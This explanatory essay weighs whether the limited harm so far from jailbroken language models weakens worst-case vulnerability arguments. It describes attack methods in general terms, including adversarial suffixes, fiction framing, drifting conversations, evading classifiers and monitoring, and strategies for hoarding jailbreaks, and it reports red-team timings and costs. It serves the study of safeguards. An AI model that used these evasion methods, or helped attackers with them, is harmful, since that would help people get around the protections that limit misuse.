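# What the limited harm from jailbroken language models shows about worst-case arguments

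## What a jailbreak is, and what the argument from limited harm claims

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public as chatbots and programming assistants. Some of what the models learn is dangerous, so developers use safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent misuse. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

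Researchers have found jailbreaks for almost all the frontier models (the most capable of their time) they have tested. Yet nobody has publicly attributed a mass-casualty attack, or anything on that scale, to misuse of these models. Much writing on AI safety relies on the worst-case vulnerability argument that a system is unsafe if some input makes it fail badly, however rare that input is in normal use. Some people take this record as evidence against the argument. Others reply that the models were until recently too weak for a jailbreak to do much damage.

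### How developers protect a model

The first layer of protection is in the model itself. After the model has learned to predict text, its developer gathers human judgments about which of its answers are better, trains a second model to imitate those judgments, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb scores well, so the model learns to refuse, but the information remains in the model. An attacker only needs to find a wording that the training did not prepare the model for. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, mentions requests presented as fiction and conversations that start harmlessly and drift.

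Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. To get past one, an attacker has to word a request so that the model understands it well enough to answer but the classifier doesn't recognize it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on the company's model Claude Fable 5, explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Some jailbreaks get answers only to requests within that margin. These are real failures of the classifier, but the attacker gains only something like routine help with finding a bug.

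Monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it cannot prevent a single bad exchange. The developer looks through records of use for patterns of abuse and publishes threat reports on some of the misuse it finds on its service. Monitoring is a bigger obstacle to someone who needs several hundred exchanges, or who has to try many wordings before one works. When the developer notices, it can ban the account, and the attacker must come back under another name without repeating the pattern that gave them away. Developers also limit who gets access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations.

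When researchers demonstrate a jailbreak, they usually show that they can get past a model's refusal training and perhaps a classifier. A person with a harmful project also has to evade monitoring and bans for as long as the project takes.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, hosted and open models

A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single harmful behavior, so the attacker must start again for the next request. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). By that measure, the group found universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models and none in the other two. Building a weapon or carrying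 out a large intrusion takes many steps, and someone with only a narrow jailbreak will get stuck at most of them.

A jailbreak's danger to victims depends on uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other tools available. In a July 2026 post that proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when (in the example) no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a model found the same flaw today, the rating would be zero, because every security scanner detects it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, takes the same approach in its own rating system. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades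 AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain in that system if existing models or tools would serve the attacker as well.

All of this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers and that users reach over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set by training, and users can run the model themselves and remove its safeguards. Classifiers, monitoring and bans are not included in the download. The effects of refusal training are, but anybody can retrain the model to undo them, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out. The Combating Terrorism Center article *Guardrails Under Test* similarly says that the guardrails on all open-weight models can probably be removed.

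Open-weight models limit how much an attacker gains by jailbreaking a hosted model. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a jailbreak gives an attacker access to abilities roughly half a year before they could get them from a model run at home with no safeguards. That lead may matter a lot if abilities are improving quickly. But for abilities that closed models have had for more than six months, the strength of a hosted model's safeguards hardly affects what a determined attacker can do.

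### Where the worst-case concern came from

The habit of judging a model by its worst input comes from computer vision. About a decade before chatbots became popular, researchers began to show that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give a wildly wrong label. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Some of the changes worked on many pictures, and some that fooled one classifier also fooled others. Defenses were slow, made classifiers worse on ordinary pictures, and typically stopped only a narrow kind of attack, so hardly anyone uses them in practice.

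Language models at first seemed harder to attack this way. People jailbroke them by hand, with some ingenuity, and automated attacks mostly failed. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, warned that attackers would exploit a model's advanced abilities in ways that simpler safety mechanisms could not detect. The same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adapted the automated attack from image models to language models. They added a string of text to the end of a harmful request. Because a model that begins its reply by agreeing tends to continue, they used a program to search for the string that made such an opening most likely.

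Zou and colleagues searched for one string that would work on many harmful requests, using small open models whose inner workings they could inspect. On Vicuna, one of these models, the method drew out 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. The strings also worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers could reach only from the outside, succeeding up to 84 percent of the time against OpenAI's models, 66 percent against Google's PaLM-2, and 2.1 percent against Claude. A filter in front of the model may partly explain the low figure for Claude, but the researchers did not expect such filters to hold, because they never had in computer vision.

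The worst-case standard suits chatbots better than image classifiers. Researchers studying image classifiers had to decide how small a change to a picture must be for a wrong label to count as the classifier's fault. No prompt should get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot, so any prompt that does shows that the safeguard has failed. Zou and colleagues took positions that both sides of the later dispute could quote. They concluded that developers should consider replacing after-the-fact repairs with something more rigorous. But they also judged that publishing their attack would do little direct harm "for the time being", since handmade jailbreaks were already circulating widely, and they expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own.

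### Catastrophic harm and ordinary harm

Misuse is catastrophic when someone deliberately uses a model in a way that causes mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Developers set a similar threshold for their strictest policies, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes as covering large-scale risks to public safety and national security. The Forum reports that developers typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with sophisticated hacking, or do AI research by itself. One of Anthropic's examples illustrates comparable damage without mass deaths: attackers use a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banking systems.

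Fraud, stolen data, ransomware against a single company and sexual images of real people do not count as catastrophic, and neither do many harms that cost far more money. Astral Codex Ten expects that criminals with open-weight models could do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, but still treats that as a different kind of risk from a biological attack that kills on a large scale. That distinction seems right. A wave of thefts from thousands of firms is a serious harm, but insurers, police and courts know how to deal with it, at least in part, which is not true of a long failure of a national power grid.

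Ordinary harms can still be large, and in one case the jailbreak itself remains just as important. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that most of the defense against misuse belongs outside the model, but it makes an exception for child sexual abuse material. That material is harmful whatever anyone then does with it, so a single successful jailbreak produces the harm directly.

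People on the two sides are often arguing about different kinds of harm. Those who say misuse is already doing damage are pointing to ordinary harm such as scams and break-ins, while those who say nothing terrible has happened are talking about catastrophes. Both can be right. Ordinary misuse is still indirect evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because it helps us judge whether attackers use these models at all, how much the models help, and how often developers catch the attackers.

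### The argument from limited harm

The argument from limited harm is that worst-case vulnerabilities matter less than feared, because models have been jailbreakable for years without catastrophe. Some skeptics reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar call it "irrelevant" that skilled attackers can defeat a model's training. They argue that a government can train its own model and a gang with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safeguards from an open one, so the defense has to be at the targets, such as social media platforms and the software that hackers attack. For catastrophic risks, they advise against relying on model training until there are fundamental breakthroughs. The security researcher Van hamme writes in *Jailbreaking*, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking,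 and we cannot (entirely) disagree!"

The version of the argument that does rest on the record can be stated in seven steps. The wording is a reconstruction and is not taken from any one writer.

1. Since 2023, researchers have managed to jailbreak almost every frontier model they have tested, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.
2. Throughout that time, people who want to cause mass harm could use these models like everyone else.
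3. If being jailbreakable were enough to make catastrophic misuse of a model likely, then given 1 and 2 there would have been at least one catastrophe by now.
4. Nobody has publicly attributed a catastrophe to the misuse of a language model.
5. So being jailbreakable is not enough to make catastrophic misuse likely.
6. What has held for jailbreakable models so far will hold for the more capable ones to come.
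7. So worst-case vulnerabilities matter less than feared, in future models as well as past ones.

The first premise is well supported. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, a speaker says, "We still have jailbroken every model we've tried to test." However, the effort required has risen, and some recent models have withstood some searches for jailbreaks. The fourth premise is weaker than the claim that no catastrophe has involved a language model, because investigators may not learn what tools an attacker used. They would investigate a mass-casualty attack thoroughly, so the difference is probably slight.

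The argument depends more than it appears to on its third premise, which assumes that enough people try, and that they try early. The base rate matters here, meaning how often an event such as a biological attack happens without help from AI. If serious attempts happen once a decade, three years without an attack are weak evidence even about a model that would help attackers a great deal. Attackers might also hold back, and *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when they would benefit from saving a strong jailbreak for a stronger model.

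The argument from limited harm doesn't apply to one common use of jailbreaks, which is as evidence about what training puts into a model. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, treats the persistence of jailbreaks as a sign that models have never really absorbed a simple rule against helping people do serious harm. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether criminals have ever used a chatbot.

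### The capability reply

The capability reply is that little harm followed because jailbroken models could not yet do much harm. Someone who gives this reply can accept everything down to step 5. They would agree that a jailbreak is not enough for a catastrophe, because the model must also know how to do something catastrophic. But they reject premise 6, that the record of weaker models carries over to stronger ones. The Combating Terrorism Center article explains that a model's capability sets the outer limit of the uplift it could give, and its guardrails determine how much of that it shares. While that limit is low, breaking the guardrails does little harm.

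People gave this explanation before it was clear whether jailbreaks would lead to catastrophes. In a 2023 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that in two or three years models would be able to do very dangerous things in science, engineering and biology, "and then a jailbreak could be life or death". The Decoder summarizes the interview in *Anthropic CEO says jailbreaking AI systems could become a matter of life*. Developers have since built the same idea into their policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Such a policy makes sense only if jailbreaks matter much less below the threshold than above it.

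But Amodei's two or three years ran out in the summer of 2026. In June of that year, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic was describing its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, weakness no longer explains why the newest models have caused no catastrophe, at least in hacking. The explanation would have to be the safeguards, the restricted access, a shortage of people who want to try, or the fact that such models have been around for only a few months. Optimists cannot count the full three years as evidence, because the models were much weaker for most of that time. If the optimists are right, catastrophic misuse will stay rare as jailbreakable models grow more capable, whereas if the capability reply is right, it will become more likely, unless safeguards or defenses at the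 targets improve as fast.

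## What theory predicts: when an exploitable weakness should lead to catastrophe

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of the worst-case vulnerability argument. It proves that if safety training makes a bad behavior rarer without removing it, some prompt will bring that behavior out. The proof shows only that such a prompt exists, and a catastrophe requires much more.

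### A proof that some jailbreak exists

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Wolf and colleagues treat these probabilities as a mixture of two sources, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. The bad source's share of the mixture before the model has read any prompt is called α, and safety training pushes it toward zero. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a given behavior, such as honesty, and the model's average score measures how well it behaves.

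A prompt changes the shares of the two sources. If a user writes a sentence that the bad source would often produce and the good source rarely would, the bad source becomes a likelier origin of the text so far, and the model gives it more weight in what it writes next. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A second quantity, β, measures how different the two sources are. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in favor of that source by roughly e^β, where e is about 2.72.

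Suppose the bad source's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The theorem then holds that for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Counted in sentences, a prompt of this length is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, even a large reduction in it adds relatively little to the length of the attack. If training makes the behavior a million times rarer, the attacker needs about 14/β more sentences. For Meta's Llama models, on behaviors such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log 1/α at 18 to 30. With ε set at 0.01, the formula gives an attack length of between just over one sentence and about seven across those ranges.

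Some common protections lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't stop the attack. If the developer starts every conversation with a protective instruction, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as well-behaved text that the attacker has to outweigh. If the developer generates many answers and shows only the best one, the required prompt length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers.

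Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on a real model, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They trained a copy further on a narrow set of examples until it showed the bad behavior, then fed sentences from the copy to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy. A protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. They found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training, and conjectured that safety training generally makes a bad behavior rarer but easier to trigger.

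The theorem doesn't give an attacker a way to find the prompt. The proof builds it by sampling from the bad source, which nobody can isolate inside a real model, so the experiment sampled from the fine-tuned copy instead. An attacker can make such a copy only if they have the model's parameters, and they would then hardly need the prompt, because the copy already behaves badly. The method would help them only if the prompt also worked on a stronger hosted model, as some of the strings that Zou and colleagues found on small open models did.

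The theorem does not cover whether the answer is useful. Its scores rate behavior one sentence at a time, and Wolf and colleagues note that longer outputs would need a different scoring function. A sentence of dangerous advice can be rated as bad behavior and also be wrong, whereas someone building a weapon needs many correct pages. The theorem also describes a model on its own, without a classifier that reads the answers or a company that bans accounts. And it requires α to be above zero, so no prompt will bring out something the model never learned.

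Under these assumptions, training that only suppresses a behavior cannot rule out a successful jailbreak. To predict catastrophes from this, we also need to know how many people try to cause them, how likely they are to succeed without the model, and how much the model helps them.

### What two quiet years can show

A simple model puts these quantities together:

Expected catastrophes a year = N × p × [1 + b(u − 1)]

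N is the number of serious attempts at mass harm each year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. The share of attackers who get past the safeguards is b, the only term the theorem concerns. The uplift, u, is the factor by which a jailbroken model multiplies the chance of success. The bracket is an average over two groups. Attackers who fail to get past the safeguards succeed with probability p, and the others with probability p × u.

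Suppose there are five serious attempts a year, each has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, and safeguards stop nobody (b = 1). These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. If successes occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number of successes. The last column shows how many times more likely two years without a success are with no uplift than with the uplift in that row.

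| Illustrative case | Catastrophes expected in two years | Chance of none | Odds in favor of "no uplift" after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift (u = 1) | 0.1 | 90% | |
| Uplift of 2, b = 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Uplift of 50, b = 1 | 5 | 0.7% | 134 to 1 |
| Uplift of 50, b = 0.1 | 0.59 | 55% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Uplift of 50 in the last three months only, b = 1 | 0.71 | 49% | 1.8 to 1 |

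Someone who began by thinking that a doubling of the risk and no uplift were equally likely should now put 52.5 percent on no uplift, which is hardly a change of mind. Someone who took a fifty-fold uplift seriously, with nothing in the attackers' way, should more or less give it up. The odds depend on how many extra catastrophes the uplift ought to have caused. A doubling ought to have caused a tenth of one, and at that pace it would take about 46 quiet years for the record to favor "no uplift" by ten to one. For a fifty-fold uplift, one year would do. (If exactly five attempts happened every year, instead of five on average, the figure of 134 would be about 930. The conclusion is the same.)

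The test is much stronger for common harms. Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 frauds a year and 10 percent succeed. Over two years, about 20,000 should succeed, give or take about 140 by chance. A 5 percent uplift would add 1,000. Analysts would still have to rule out other causes, but they could see the rise. Catastrophes are so rare that even a 100 percent uplift could easily produce no visible increase.

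The table also shows that we can learn little from the record about why it is quiet. If one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, a fifty-fold uplift produces the same expected number of catastrophes as a roughly six-fold uplift with no safeguards. Assuming only one attempt every two years weakens the evidence by just as much. If the capability reply is right and the models became dangerous only three months ago, the years before that provide almost no evidence.

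The limited harm so far is therefore real evidence against the claim that any jailbroken chatbot since 2023 would have let almost anyone who wanted to cause mass death do so. It barely counts against the fear that models have doubled a small risk, or are about to multiply it. Holding N fixed, as the formula does, somewhat understates the optimists' case. A very helpful model would presumably tempt people who had never thought an attack was feasible, so with a large uplift we would expect more than five attempts.

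Nobody has good estimates of the quantities the theory needs. Karnofsky (2026), who helps run Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, gives his own views on it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the company activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. He says that more than nine months and a large randomized trial later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

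### Six explanations and what each predicts

At least six explanations fit the limited harm so far. Several can be true at once, but they predict different outcomes from here.

If the capability reply is right, u has been close to 1, and harm should rise as models become more capable, even if the safeguards, the criminals and the targets stay the same. Open-weight models are the best place to test this, since safeguards can't be what holds attackers back there. Controlled experiments should also find that an older unguarded model helps people little more than a search engine does, while a newer one helps much more.

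Perhaps hardly anyone wants to kill strangers on a large scale, in which case N is tiny. Better models would then lead to more fraud and theft, which many people are willing to commit, but not to more attempts at mass killing. Police would uncover few plots for mass killing, even hopeless ones. This is probably the most comforting explanation, but a tiny N gives less protection than it seems to. With one attempt every two years and a fifty-fold uplift on a 1 percent chance of success, the model above still predicts a catastrophe about every four years.

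Another possibility is that a model can't do the hard steps of an attack for anyone. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about making pathogens is readily available on the internet. They say the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. If bottlenecks like these explain the limited harm so far, we should find plots that failed at a physical step despite sound advice. A shortage of attackers would not produce such failures. We should also see AI make a difference in hacking well before it does in biological attacks, since hackers can do most of their work on a computer.

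Safeguards may also work as friction, stopping few determined people but slowing everyone down enough that some give up. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that a FAR.AI speaker needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The layers around the model add to the friction. Besides classifiers, monitoring and access limits, Anthropic's report on its stronger protections lists rewards for people who report jailbreaks, intelligence on attackers, and rapid response to new techniques. If friction is the explanation, misuse of equally capable models should vary with how well their developers guard them. Attackers should drift toward unguarded models even when those are somewhat less capable, and a developer's records should show people abandoning projects after refusals or bans. None of this would happen if the models were simply too weak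 to be worth breaking.

Harm, or a model's part in it, might also go undetected, and ordinary crime is far easier to miss than a mass-casualty attack. Nobody else sees what a person does with an open-weight model at home. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that even for hosted models there is no reliable evidence on how well monitoring works, because developers publish so little about it. This explanation predicts that seized computers and newly opened company records will show more AI use than anyone had reported. It also predicts that losses from fraud and break-ins will grow faster than the number of cases linked to AI.

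The sixth explanation is that skilled attackers have strong jailbreaks and are saving them. If so, misuse should surge soon after the release of a much more capable model, with techniques that also work on earlier models. Unlike the other five, this explanation implies that the safeguards are weaker than they look.

### Whether attackers would really wait

The case for waiting comes from *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, which contains a small model of an attacker's choice. A jailbreak loses its value over time, because the developer may discover and fix it. Let h be its half-life, the number of months after which there is an even chance that it no longer works. Meanwhile the models improve, and so does what the attacker can do with one. Let τ be the number of months in which capabilities double, and suppose that each doubling adds one more unit of value. The expected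 value of waiting Δ months is then

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the attacker does best by waiting h/0.69 − τ months, or not at all if that is negative. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found a doubling time that the post puts at roughly 4.3 months. With that figure, waiting pays whenever a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should keep it for about 13 months. The post compares jailbreaks with secret software flaws, which by one estimate last about five years before somebody discloses them. With a half-life of five years, the best delay is almost seven.

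This reasoning about incentives seems right, and intelligence agencies do stockpile software flaws for similar reasons. But it is a much weaker explanation of why so little has happened.

Hoarding a jailbreak makes sense only if using it would get it fixed. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so an attacker who strips the safeguards from one can use it today and use a better model next year. If open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best hosted ones, hoarding can explain at most the absence of harm that requires those last six months of progress.

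The long period without a catastrophe is also a problem for the idea that attackers are hoarding jailbreaks. Under the formula, they should wait for a certain time and then act. An attacker who found a jailbreak with a half-life of one year in July 2023 should have used it in the summer of 2024. Still holding it in October 2026 would make sense only if its half-life were about two and a half years, and developers replace their models much more often than that. Some jailbreaks may last that long, since very common ones sometimes work on new models, according to the post. But attackers also keep finding new jailbreaks and would be using the older ones in the meantime, so this kind of hoarding would only delay harm.

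The result is sensitive to the assumptions about value and patience. The formula ignores the chance that an attacker will be arrested, lose interest or run out of money. If half of all groups drop out within a year for such reasons, and the jailbreak also has a half-life of a year, the best delay falls from 13 months to a little over four. If instead the value of misuse doubles along with capabilities, the formula implies that anyone whose jailbreak has a half-life longer than the doubling time should wait forever, which no real attacker would do.

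Someone who wants money has a reason to use a working jailbreak now, because the profit is available now. Someone who wants to carry out one enormous attack has a reason to wait until a model is good enough to help. But that person is inactive because present models are too weak, so this explanation is the capability reply with the added assumption that attackers are saving jailbreaks for later. The post says that many competent attackers probably haven't taken up jailbreaking because the models are still too weak for their purposes.

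So I would not lean on hoarding to explain three quiet years.

### Defending the model or defending the target

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think that people in this dispute often look for safety in the wrong place. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model usually lacks. Someone attacking a company might scan employees' public profiles, choose a target, write a convincing email and then use the stolen password. Each task is ordinary, and only the attacker's own program shows how they fit together. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell marketing from phishing, so the developer must either block both or allow both.

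On this view, an attacker often doesn't need a jailbreak, because a series of innocent questions will do. In terms of the formula, b is close to 1 whatever the developer does in training. Wolf and colleagues also concluded that training of this kind can't make a model safe, and they called for more reliable ways to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenses at the targets, such as mail filters and browser warnings to stop phishing, and checks on who buys dangerous materials to prevent biological weapons. They also think testers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes", and instead find out what attackers can do that they couldn't do before, so that defenders get a warning.

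They still see some value in safeguards. They accept that training slows down casual attackers, and they think monitoring is a much easier problem than refusal, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each by itself.

The weak point in their position is that somebody has to build the downstream defenses. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting access to models gains at most a few months, and that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover. But they also write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and at real risk, and that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming. If they are right on both counts, we can't infer much about the next few years from the limited harm so far, because future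 harm depends on investments that, by their own account, governments have mostly not made.

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to improve very quickly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it agrees that downstream controls are valuable, but mainly early on, while AI is close to human ability. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password is enough against anyone but Mossad, and nothing is enough against Mossad. Ordinary computer security assumes that the attacker will spend less than a state would and that the legal order will survive the attack. Neither assumption would hold against a superintelligent AI acting against people.

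That argument is about AI systems with hostile goals of their own, and only part of it applies to human misuse. A phishing filter doesn't stop working just because a criminal has a jailbroken model. It would start to fail if the model gave an ordinary criminal something like the abilities of an intelligence agency, and the two groups disagree about whether that will happen soon. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years.

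AI Futures Project's other objection applies more directly to the argument from limited harm. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the curve of infections, and "base-raters" noted that most alarming predictions fail. AI Futures Project thinks that people who set aside risks as speculative are repeating the base-raters' mistake by treating great uncertainty as a reason to feel safe. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads two quiet years as strong evidence about a new and much more capable model. But the comparison slightly favors the worried side, because the growthers had a rising count of infections, whereas people worried about jailbreaks can point to models' rising abilities but not to a rising number of catastrophes.

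A third position is that the safeguards are nearly irrelevant to the most dangerous users. Karnofsky counts robustness to jailbreaks as a partial success of Anthropic's policy, though he is unsure that it was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a comment on the post. He believes that basically all models can be jailbroken "with roughly 10 hours of effort", so anyone serious about building biological weapons "is at most minorly inconvenienced". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy's revision, also quotes him calling the old version "obviously unworkable".

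The replies somewhat weakened the case for his figure. The example he had linked to concerned a chemical weapon, which the safeguards in question didn't cover at the time. One of the researchers behind it said that they had later got past the biological safeguards too, with a general method that took about 40 person-hours, and that the developer had since fixed the weakness. Others pointed out that trying many wordings makes an attacker easier to catch, and that someone who can't judge the answers may get several false ones and be unable to pick out the true one. Habryka said that he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong.

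Whether the number is 10 or 40 makes little difference to a project that lasts a year. It matters more how often the attacker has to do it again. Suppose a project needs 50 separate jailbreaks and each carries a 5 percent chance that the developer notices and bans the account. Fewer than one attacker in twelve would get through without a ban. With one universal jailbreak, nineteen in twenty would. (These numbers are illustrative too, and a banned attacker can come back under another name.)

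Habryka could be right about serious attackers and the safeguards could still prevent most of the harm, because the people who get past them most easily may be the people who need the model least. Suppose five attackers would be equally likely to succeed without AI. One is a professional who always defeats the safeguards and whom the model makes twice as likely to succeed. The other four are novices whom the model would make fifty times as likely to succeed, but each has only a one-in-fifty chance of getting past the safeguards. Together, the five would cause about twice as many catastrophes as they would without AI, compared with about forty times as many if there were no safeguards. The formula would predict more than nine times as many with safeguards if we used the group's average b and average u. The safeguards do little against a professional team, though, and the risk it poses depends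 on how much a model can add to what the team already knows.

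## Red-team tests: how hard the models are to jailbreak

The 40 person-hours mentioned in reply to Habryka are a typical result of a red-team test, in which people who mean no harm attack a system the way a criminal might. The argument from limited harm starts from the claim that such tests have broken nearly every leading model. That claim has held up well, though it is less certain for the best-defended models of 2026 than for earlier ones.

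### Who attacks, and what counts as success

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's own procedure for red-teaming the classifiers that guard its models. Attackers in a bounty program reach the defended model through its API and look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight harmful questions Anthropic gives them, which come from different categories. An answer counts as detailed if another language model gives it at least half the score of an answer to the same question from a model with no safeguards.

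Effort is harder to measure than success. Participants report their own hours. Anthropic also counts their queries, but only for people whose requests the classifier refuses more than 5 percent of the time, because some participants may be using their access for things other than red-teaming.

Other testers measure difficulty differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models, reports how many hours its own experts needed. They cooperate with the developers and sometimes get access to a model before its public release. FAR.AI automates its attacks and reports their cost in dollars. Testers also define success differently. An attack that fails on one request in eight counts as universal under FAR.AI's rule but doesn't meet Anthropic's standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report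 from the research group GovAI, starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. One tester's hours or dollars therefore can't be compared with another's, and the most informative comparisons are between models that the same people attacked in the same way.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. That count includes models AISI examined for their abilities, so it probably did not try to jailbreak all of them. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked. The jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

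The earlier figures of ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another, released six months later, come from AISI. For the first model, an expert only had to find and apply a publicly known attack, while for the second, the experts had to invent a new one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI puts the difference at roughly 40-fold, since seven hours is 42 times ten minutes.

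That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems, and AISI doesn't say whether the same company built both, so the ratio shouldn't be read as a growth rate. It also partly depends on which attacks were already circulating. The ten minutes is the time needed to use an existing attack, and doesn't include the time someone else spent inventing it. If the new attack on the second system had leaked, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. On the other hand, specialists developed the new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a comparable one.

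Xander Davies of AISI, the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, and the institute itself both credit models' improved resistance to jailbreaks to deliberate investment by companies, such as extra training, separate classifiers, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. Davies says that when he started in this field, people thought smarter models might simply understand what was going on and refuse, but he hasn't seen that become the main source of improvement. In a public competition AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

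Companies have made that investment very unevenly. Davies says one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. In some cases, AISI's testers found that a model answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

If this is right, the capability reply becomes more worrying. Competition makes models more capable regardless of concerns about misuse, but safeguards get stronger only where a company decides to pay for the improvement. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving. His team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and he thinks the field is a long way from protecting models against dedicated adversaries.

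### From $58 to more than $14,000

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published on July 29, 2026, estimates the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, all attacked under identical conditions. FAR.AI's researchers collected public jailbreaks, added a few of their own, and had a program combine them. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, puts the number of combined attacks at about 1,500. Some combinations were random, and others favored the ingredients that an in-house expert thought most likely to work. In all, FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

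| Model | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Yes | $58 ($24 for cyber attacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Yes | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | No | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models. The $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI says the cost of a jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between models, and the $14,000 figure for Fable 5 is about 240 times $58. The gap could be much larger, because $14,000 is only a lower limit and nobody has shown that Fable 5 can be jailbroken for that amount. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, found none, and estimated that an attacker searching in the same way would have to spend at least $14,000.

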